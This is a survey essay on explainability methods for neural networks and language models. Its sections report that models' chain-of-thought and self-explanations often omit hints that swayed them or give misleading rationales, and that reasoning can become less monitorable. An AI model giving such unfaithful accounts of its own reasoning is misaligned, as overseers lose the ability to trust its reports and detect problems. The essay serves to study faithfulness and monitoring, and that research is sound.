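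This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. For a simple class of random curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score doesn't match the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then tried to use the feature scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked the predictions by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

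Both questions in these experiments are about small changes, which favours methods that look only near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. These results show that Shapley values are a poor guide to how the output responds to small changes in a feature, but not that they are wrong as shares of a total.

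The theorem needs features that can take more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so for text the theorem applies most naturally to the numbers in a token's vector. But a similar problem remains for whole words. In the earlier table, deleting a word lowers the output by 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the function, even though the three functions have identical Shapley values.

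### Later results

*VARSHAP* (2025) responds to the theorem by proposing a more local, variance-based alternative to SHAP, because SHAP's scores can depend on how the model behaves far from the input. This is sensible for questions about small changes, but it can't replace a comparison with a distant baseline when the user wants one.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns correlated features. Suppose "great" and "love" nearly always appear together in the training reviews. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on "great", while another produces an equally accurate network that relies mainly on "love". A faithful ranking must put a different word first for each network, so it can't also be stable, meaning the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two words unranked, which makes it incomplete. Someone explaining one deployed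 model can give up stability, since it doesn't matter what another training run would have produced.

Günther and colleagues ask whether explanations of single predictions reveal anything about a complicated model. They start with the set of models that could be the real one, given its prediction on an input, and keep only those that would produce the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the original, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

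By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Knowing that the slope at the film review is zero tells us nothing about the model's output on other reviews, because such a function can take any value a short distance away. SHAP and Anchors are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues conclude that, without further guarantees, these explanations provide no tangible information about complex models.

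That conclusion is too strong for someone who only wants to know about one prediction, because the slope at that input is still a fact about the model. But it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to generalise from a few explanations. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. The analysis covers tabular data, and defining such a region for a film review would take more work.

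### Running the model on the changes that matter

The impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from a score, but they can still learn more by running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it directly. For example, one can test whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark by changing the watermark's pixels many times and recording the outputs.

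They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for ten features if the output can't change faster than the input. The test would then have an over 90% chance of detecting that 5% changes in the features can move the output by more than 1%, and it would never give a false positive. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

For a text as short as the film review, a researcher can run the model on every set of deletions and report all the results, so no one needs to summarise them in one score per word. For a longer review, the researcher has to decide which changes to test.

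## Whether a model's own explanation is the one it acted on

Gradients and deletions estimate from outside which words a model used, whereas a self-explanatory model supplies an explanation along with its prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the explanation faithful. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is *causally* faithful if the prediction depends on it, and *explanatorily* faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the prediction. Only an explanation that comes before the answer can be causally faithful, but one that comes afterwards can still be explanatorily faithful, just as a person can truthfully explain yesterday's decision.

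A causally faithful explanation, meaning one the prediction depends on, doesn't necessarily show what in the input led to the prediction. Suppose a model reads the review "This movie is great. I love it.", writes the explanation "The reviewer admired the acting", and then outputs "positive" because of that explanation. The review never mentions acting, so the explanation doesn't reveal what in the review led to the label.

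### Modules and rationales

A neural module network's program produces its answer, which seems a strong reason to consider the network faithful, but its modules may not do what their names suggest. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues tested this with questions about images and passages of text, and found that the modules' intermediate outputs often differed from the expected ones.

Training on final answers alone allows this. In the program that compares donuts with bagels, both "count" modules could output twice the true number, 10 and 6 instead of 5 and 3. The comparison would still be right every time, so training would not correct the counts. Subramanian and colleagues also trained the modules on the correct intermediate outputs and redesigned some of them. This made the modules much more faithful but slightly reduced accuracy.

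Rationale models have a similar problem. The predictor sees only the words that an extractor selects, but Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in 2021 that the extractor can signal the label through superficial features of the extract, such as its length. For example, it might learn to select one word for positive reviews and two for negative ones. Given the film review, it could then select only "movie", and the predictor would output "positive" because it received one word. The predictor used only the extract, but anyone who takes "movie" as the reason will misunderstand the decision.

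### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Chain of thought gives a weaker guarantee of faithfulness, because the model can still see the question when it answers. To test whether the reasoning text includes what influenced an answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the text mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned hints that biased their answers. One hint was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

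*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested causal faithfulness by cutting a model's written reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model answer. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. Models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and larger models relied on it less in most tasks. But a model that doesn't rely on its written reasoning may be able to answer correctly without it, and the reasoning could still be a fair account of why the answer is right.

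Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, often don't mention the hints they use. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

These studies mainly counted how often models failed to mention a hint that had influenced them, so a model that credited every answer to a hint would have scored perfectly. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, also counted false attributions. They gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer and checked whether the final answer shown to the user credited the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing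 it, but in at most one of four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected it or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it.

Nine of the models credited influential suggestions only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the non-influential ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. No model's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was above 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. A suggestion missing from the final answer may still appear in the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which reasoning models acknowledged misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

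OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting problems in the model's behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that hint tests depend on a weakness that tends to disappear as models improve. A model that is no longer swayed by a hint has nothing to disclose, so the test can't measure its faithfulness. The paper quotes Anthropic's statement that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was faithful.

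### Explanations that help predict a model

The alternative that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes is a version of simulatability. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, knows this answer and guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is the improvement as a proportion of the largest possible improvement:

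NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they add 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 33%. A negative NSG means the explanations mislead the predictor.

The result depends on which similar cases the researchers choose. If a language model edits the original case, it can produce a medically impossible patient. If the new case is very different from the original, it tests what the predictor knows about the first model's general beliefs. The researchers therefore used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. They took 7,000 pairs from seven datasets and tested 18 models with five predictors. The datasets covered subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas.

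Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The average NSG was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers limits the NSG they can reach, but Qwen3-32B scored 36% against a limit of 78%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

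About 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The researchers tested whether models have special knowledge of their own decisions by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

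| Model family | Own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, which the paper takes as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But explanations from other models, which had no access to the first model's reasons, delivered 88–95% of the gain, so most of the benefit must come from ways of judging cases that the models share. The rest may not require introspection either. A model that generally gives age a lot of weight may mention it whenever it discusses a patient, without any access to how it reached a particular decision. The experiment is good evidence that self-explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that they report what led to a single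 answer.

### Inserted words and flipped predictions

Another test uses counterfactual intervention. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and checked whether its new explanation mentioned the inserted word. In one case, they changed "the building" to "the greyish building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground. Before the change, Qwen 2.5 72B assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left open whether he was outdoors. Afterward, it assigned a 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors, and its explanation didn't mention "greyish".

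Counting only such omissions would again reward the wrong behaviour, because a model could pass by repeating the whole question in every explanation. A metric called phi-CCT instead uses the correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned. Its weakness is that few random words change an answer, so the correlation favours short explanations. With invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer and the model writes both long and short explanations:

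| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 18 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 0.11 |
| Short | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 0.21 |

The short explanations get the higher correlation although they miss more than half of the influential words. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed F-AUROC. They prompt a model for explanations of several lengths and plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. The two rows above would together give an area of about 0.78.

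In tests of 75 models, the larger instruction-tuned models within each family scored higher. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger models rely less on their reasoning text, because that test measured causal faithfulness and this one measures explanatory faithfulness. However, the tests used ordinary common-sense questions, which give a model little incentive to hide anything. A model can also mention a word without saying that the word changed its answer.

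Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to edit a text just enough to change their own prediction, then ran the models on the edited text to check whether the prediction changed. Across ten models, the rate of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The rise may partly reflect a better understanding of the task, because a model that can make a review negative can succeed without information about how it classified the original.

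When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key words first, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with words that people had marked as relevant, which made the explanations more plausible. But the explanations were also less faithful, since the edits changed the prediction less often.

### Comparing the explanation with the model's representations

All these tests treat the model as a black box. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for the content of its explanation. They asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. If the model answers "Sweden" and explains that the director was Ingmar Bergman, his name should appear in the model's representations while it works out the answer. They had a language model describe these representations in words, using a method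 called Patchscopes, and counted the explanation as faithful if the name appeared in at least one description.

When the answers were right, 48% of explanations passed for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 69% for the largest. The models may have reached some answers by a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden, and then explained them with a step they never took. But Patchscopes may also have missed names the models had encoded. Finding "Ingmar Bergman" shows only that the model encoded the name, not that it used it.

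Bhan and colleagues used stronger evidence to test explanations of how models classified news articles and legal documents. They subtracted the direction for each concept in the explanation from the model's representations and measured the effect on the probability of the predicted label. For correct predictions, the average share of an explanation's concepts that passed this test ranged from 53% to 96% across models and datasets. The middle-sized Gemma model did best on news, so faithfulness didn't always increase with model size.

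They also found a direction that distinguished faithful from unfaithful explanations. Of the explanations for two-step questions that had initially failed the test, 9–11% passed after this direction was added to the representations, which is a modest improvement.

### Are these tests fair to self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests based on altered inputs don't suit self-explanations, for three reasons:

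- Language models can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so one run proves little.
- Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change an answer, so a change in the answer may have little to do with the word that a researcher altered.
- A model may ignore the text and answer from its own knowledge, or it may refuse an altered question or exploit patterns in it.

The first objection is a reason to improve the experiments, not to replace them. Zhou and colleagues ran each model four times without the suggestion, and the study of NSG estimated how much randomness lowered the scores. The second objection is a reason to compare important changes with trivial ones. But if a comma changed the answer, an explanation that cites only medical evidence is incomplete.

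The third objection partly supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an explanation was unfaithful if the prediction stays the same after someone hides the words the explanation cites. This rule would identify a model that cites the text but answers from memory. But it is too broad as a general rule, because it would also classify the correct explanation of the program that stops after finding "great" as unfaithful.

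The objections therefore limit what a single altered input can show, but they don't rule out carefully controlled tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues would also like researchers to ask whether explanations help people make good decisions, though they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers have no collection of faithful explanations to train on, so recent methods identify what affected the model's answers and train the model to report it.

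In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) masked one word at a time to find which one most affected the prediction. They then trained models to name that word, mask it or replace it. They counted an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the prediction. For a 13-billion-parameter model on sentiment, the success rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming the word and from 30% to 60% for replacing it.

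Even the explanations used to train this model to name words passed the test only 30% of the time, because removing one word often isn't enough to change a prediction. If a text contains both "great" and "love", for example, removing one leaves the other. The training carried over to new tasks mainly for naming words, where training on sentiment added 7 percentage points on natural language inference and 4 on news topics. Both the training and the test involve changing words, so these gains show that the models got better at predicting the effects of such edits.

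Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into a model's input and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning a word that had changed its answer or leaving out one that hadn't. The correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. In a separate experiment, they trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this but still didn't mention the word in their explanations, which suggests that recognizing an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

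Cheah and colleagues also trained models on hints about someone's opinion, but they report the same scores for both kinds of training, 0.664 and 0.607, which looks like an error. When they tested Llama on these hints after training it only on random words, the correlation was 0.18, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. They labelled which words were influential before training and didn't update the labels afterwards, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels.

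Zhou and colleagues trained models to end each answer with a line naming the information they relied on, or "none". They worked out the correct line by running the model again without that information. The table shows the results for user suggestions.

| Model | Influential suggestions omitted, before → after | Non-influential suggestions credited, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
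| Qwen3 14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Balanced accuracy after training was 0.85 to 0.90, but a simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89. A harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where that rule is no better than guessing. For the three models with results on this test, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82, so they had learned more than the rule.

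Training a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning didn't have the same effect. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 for the reasoning but only 0.50 for the final answer. A developer who wants users to see what influenced an answer apparently has to train the model to include that information in the answer itself.

The range of training examples also affected the results. After training on four sources of information, Qwen3 8B improved on two it hadn't seen, from 0.51 to 0.75 for question metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for claims of expertise. It hardly improved on notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. Training it only on user suggestions lowered its score for the results of software tools from 0.72 to 0.53.

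Zhou and colleagues claim only that their models report influences more accurately, not that they introspect. The models' reasoning often includes a draft of the final line. After training, the final line contradicted that draft in 26% of these cases, up from 2%, so a user could get an accurate statement that doesn't come from the reasoning above it. For high-stakes answers, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model with each piece of information removed in turn, instead of relying on the model's own report of what influenced it.

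## Whether the five families still divide the methods

Zhou and colleagues trained models to end each answer with their own explanation, which the models learned to write from the results of counterfactual interventions. This method combines two of the five families. A classification should ideally cover every method and place each in only one family, but Lyu and colleagues' taxonomy has trouble with both requirements.

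One reason is that the division sorts methods by two principles. Four of the families differ in the evidence they gather, while self-explanatory models differ from the rest in when the explanation is produced. A method can therefore fit two families. *SelfExplain*, for example, has a layer built into the classifier that retrieves similar phrases from the training data. Lyu and colleagues call it self-explanatory but discuss it under similarity-based methods, a family they classify as post-hoc in their comparison.

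"Evidence" is also ambiguous when a method measures one thing to estimate another. Influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining without an example, and Lyu and colleagues classify them by this intervention rather than by the gradients. Several newer methods are ambiguous in the same way.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces one internal value at a time and reruns the model each time, which is impractical for very large models. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

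*Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a faster substitute, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is an activation, M is a score computed from the model's output, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The method is gradient × input applied inside the network, with another run as the baseline. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching when testing every attention head at each of 100 tokens in GPT-2 XL.

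The network for min(1, x1 + x2) shows when the estimate works. It computes z = 1 − x1 − x2, then h = max(0, z), and outputs 1 − h. The clean input is the film review, which contains "great" and "love", and the corrupted input is a review with neither word. Patching in the opposite direction uses the gradient from the clean run.

| Value replaced | Direction | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
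| h | Clean value into corrupted run | +1 | +1 |
| h | Corrupted value into clean run | −1 | −1 |
| z | Clean value into corrupted run | +1 | +2 |
| z | Corrupted value into clean run | −1 | 0 |

The estimate is exact for h because the output is a linear function of h. A ReLU lies between z and the output, so the estimate for z is double the true effect in one direction and misses it completely in the other.

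Kramár and colleagues found the same kind of miss in attention, because attention weights barely respond to small changes when they are close to 0 or 1. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps.

They also found that the gradient estimate can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, and the component looks unimportant. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

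Both papers recommend using the method for screening, then checking the highest-scoring components with activation patching. This check catches components that only seem important, but it may miss important ones that scored too low.

Attribution patching's estimates vary widely in accuracy. Nanda found them decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as a token's whole running vector. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates correlate fairly weakly with activation patching results (R² = 0.27) and overestimate effects about twofold. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) found no significant correlation in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into actions. For one kind of change to the instruction, attribution patching predicted the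 largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the table of second derivatives of M with respect to that activation, the largest part of the error is usually

½ δᵀHδ

Adding this term corrects the estimate but requires one more backward pass. Dividing the term's size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, where values near 1 or above are a warning. For example, if M(a) = 10a − a² and a patch raises a from 0 to 4, the gradient estimate is 40 and the correction is −16. The corrected value of 24 is exact, and the score of 0.4 indicates a substantial error in the original estimate.

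The correction relies on the network being smooth. In the small function, the second derivative of the ReLU is 0 on both sides of its corner, so the reliability score for z is 0 even when the estimate is double the true effect. Zhang and Wang argue that the smoother units in standard transformers satisfy their assumption. For larger patches, they split the change into several steps, and five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

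Another approach uses real interventions to correct the estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error in GPT-2, which suggests that a few exact measurements can correct much of the error.

Attribution patching estimates the result of an intervention, but it does so using a gradient. If the families are meant to help users anticipate what could go wrong, it therefore belongs with the backpropagation-based methods. Influence functions belong there for the same reason.

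### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how a model's internal features led to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. It has five steps:

1. **Learn features.** Train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token's vector separately from attention. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
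2. **Replace the MLPs.** Substitute these features for the MLPs on the chosen prompt. Freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their original values, and add the transcoder's errors back in as separate *error nodes*. The output then matches the original exactly.
3. **Trace the effects.** For each active feature s and later feature t, compute aₛ · w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the gradient of t's input with respect to it. Because the other nonlinear parts are frozen, these effects add up to the total input of t.
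4. **Simplify.** Remove the nodes that matter least to the output, and group features with similar roles by hand. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. **Check.** Change the features in the original model and see whether the consequences match the graph.

The exact match in step 2 comes from the corrections. Without them, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the model's next token on only half of the test prompts.

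The graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59 contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One feature responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. Other features put the sum at around 92. Together, these paths produced 95.

Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6". The model answered 98, which kept the tens digit but had the last digit of 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the two paths are partly separate. But when they did the same to "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph identified features that affect the answer, but it did not fully predict the effect of changing them.

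More general checks gave similar results. For pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The researchers also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features, kept attention frozen and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These checks therefore support the broad outline of a graph more than its individual arrows.

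The method also leaves out some parts of the computation:

- **Attention.** Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it showed that the model chose B because a feature marked that option as correct, but not how the model knew that 1945 was the right year.
- **Errors.** Nobody can trace an error node further back. In a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.
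- **Inactive features.** The graph normally includes only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature is off, as the small function's network does for the film review.

Researchers have since extended the method. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, published replications and extensions by people from five organisations. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from a model's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features and automatically describes groups of those neurons. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to the image generator FLUX.1. It tests the graphs by removing single features from the original model, because a graph can be consistent with the replacement model and still be wrong about the original.

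Other work uses the graphs to assess a model's text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected reasoning tokens to check whether the written reasoning matches the computation. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) trains a classifier on the shape of the graphs to predict when a system that looks up documents gives an unfaithful answer. The correlation between shape and unfaithful answers may be useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the shapes cause those answers.

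An attribution graph doesn't fit into one family. Its features come from analysing internal structures, its arrows are gradients, and its checks are interventions.

### From a component back to the training data

Unlike attribution graphs, which explain a prediction, *mechanistic data attribution* (MDA) explains why a model has a particular component. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) mainly studies *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

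MDA changes two things in an influence function. It replaces the loss on a test example with a measure of how well the component does its job, and it restricts the gradients and the Hessian to that component's weights:

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on training example z, and f measures the component's behaviour. The result estimates how much z contributed to the component.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining four small language models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when induction heads usually appear. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads develop faster. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, which makes sense for a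 component that continues patterns.

This is stronger support than influence functions usually get, because the researchers retrained the models. But the altered models eventually reached similar scores for their induction heads, so the selected examples mainly affected how fast the heads formed. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues inspected the top-ranked examples without retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

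MDA returns training examples, as similarity-based methods do, but it selects them with gradients and checks them by intervention. It also falls outside the stated subject of Lyu and colleagues' taxonomy, which is methods that explain why a model made certain predictions. Knowing where an induction head came from doesn't explain why the film review was labelled "positive". Someone would first have to show that the head affected that label.

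### Sorting by what receives credit

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose sorting methods by what receives credit for the output. It can go to input features, training data or components of the model. They argue that separate research communities developed methods for each, but used the same three techniques:

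| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | SHAP | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Gradient | Integrated gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the bottom row are closely parallel. LIME fits a linear model to the effects of hiding words. Datamodels fits one to the effects of leaving out training data, retraining the original model each time, and COAR fits one to the effects of removing the original model's components.

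Zhang and colleagues hope that researchers working in one column will borrow from another. In their more detailed table, the cell for second derivatives and components was empty, and they suggested that researchers explore the Hessian there. A year later, Zhang and Wang used the Hessian to correct attribution patching. Their work may not have been prompted by the suggestion, but it shows that useful methods can be found by filling empty cells.

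The grid also helps explain why methods in different columns fail in similar ways. Attribution patching gets z wrong because the gradient describes a small change and the patch is large. Influence functions can misestimate the effect of removing a training example for the same reason.

Even methods within one column can be more alike than the division into five families implies. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 framework by Han and colleagues in which eight feature-scoring methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler model near the input. They differ only in what counts as near and how they measure the approximation's error. Lyu and colleagues split these methods between two families.

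But the three techniques leave out much of what the five families cover. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some methods, such as those based on sparse autoencoders, don't fit. Here is how the two schemes treat some of the methods from earlier sections:

| Method | Family | What receives credit | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity-based | Training data | None of the three |
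| Attention heat map | Internal structures | Input features | None of the three |
| Integrated gradients | Backpropagation-based | Input features | Gradient |
| LIME | Counterfactual intervention | Input features | Linear approximation |
| Influence functions | Counterfactual intervention | Training data | Gradient |
| Chain of thought | Self-explanatory | Nothing is scored | None of the three |

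An attention heat map, integrated gradients and LIME can all highlight the same words in a film review, and grouping methods by whether they assign credit to parts of the input puts all three together. But each can be wrong for a different reason. The attention weights may have had no effect on the label, the baseline for integrated gradients may have been badly chosen, or LIME's altered reviews may have been too unlike real ones.

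The kind of evidence also matters in one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples. They suggest that feature scores might not reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while component attribution might find neurons that encode biased patterns. But a model can encode something without using it, as BERT's last layer did with phrase boundaries. Neurons that encode biased patterns would be evidence of bias in a prediction only if changing them changed the prediction, and the label "component attribution" applies whether or not it does.

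They also list human evaluation among the shared ways to judge attributions and call it a gold standard in many cases, although it measures only plausibility.

A third option is to describe each method by several properties instead of assigning it to a group, as Danilevsky and colleagues did with their five axes. This avoids most disputes about where a method belongs, but a user still has to know which property is relevant to faithfulness.

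The best argument for the five families is that they sort methods mainly by the kind of evidence they use. They would do this better if a method could belong to more than one family and if "built-in" were treated as a separate property. *SelfExplain* would then be a built-in method that uses similarity, and the fifth family would keep the methods whose evidence is the model's own account or its readable structure.

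This change would also make the families more useful for the newer methods. Anyone shown an attribution graph could ask for all three kinds of evidence it should rest on. If nobody has changed the features in the original model, the graph is still a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer.
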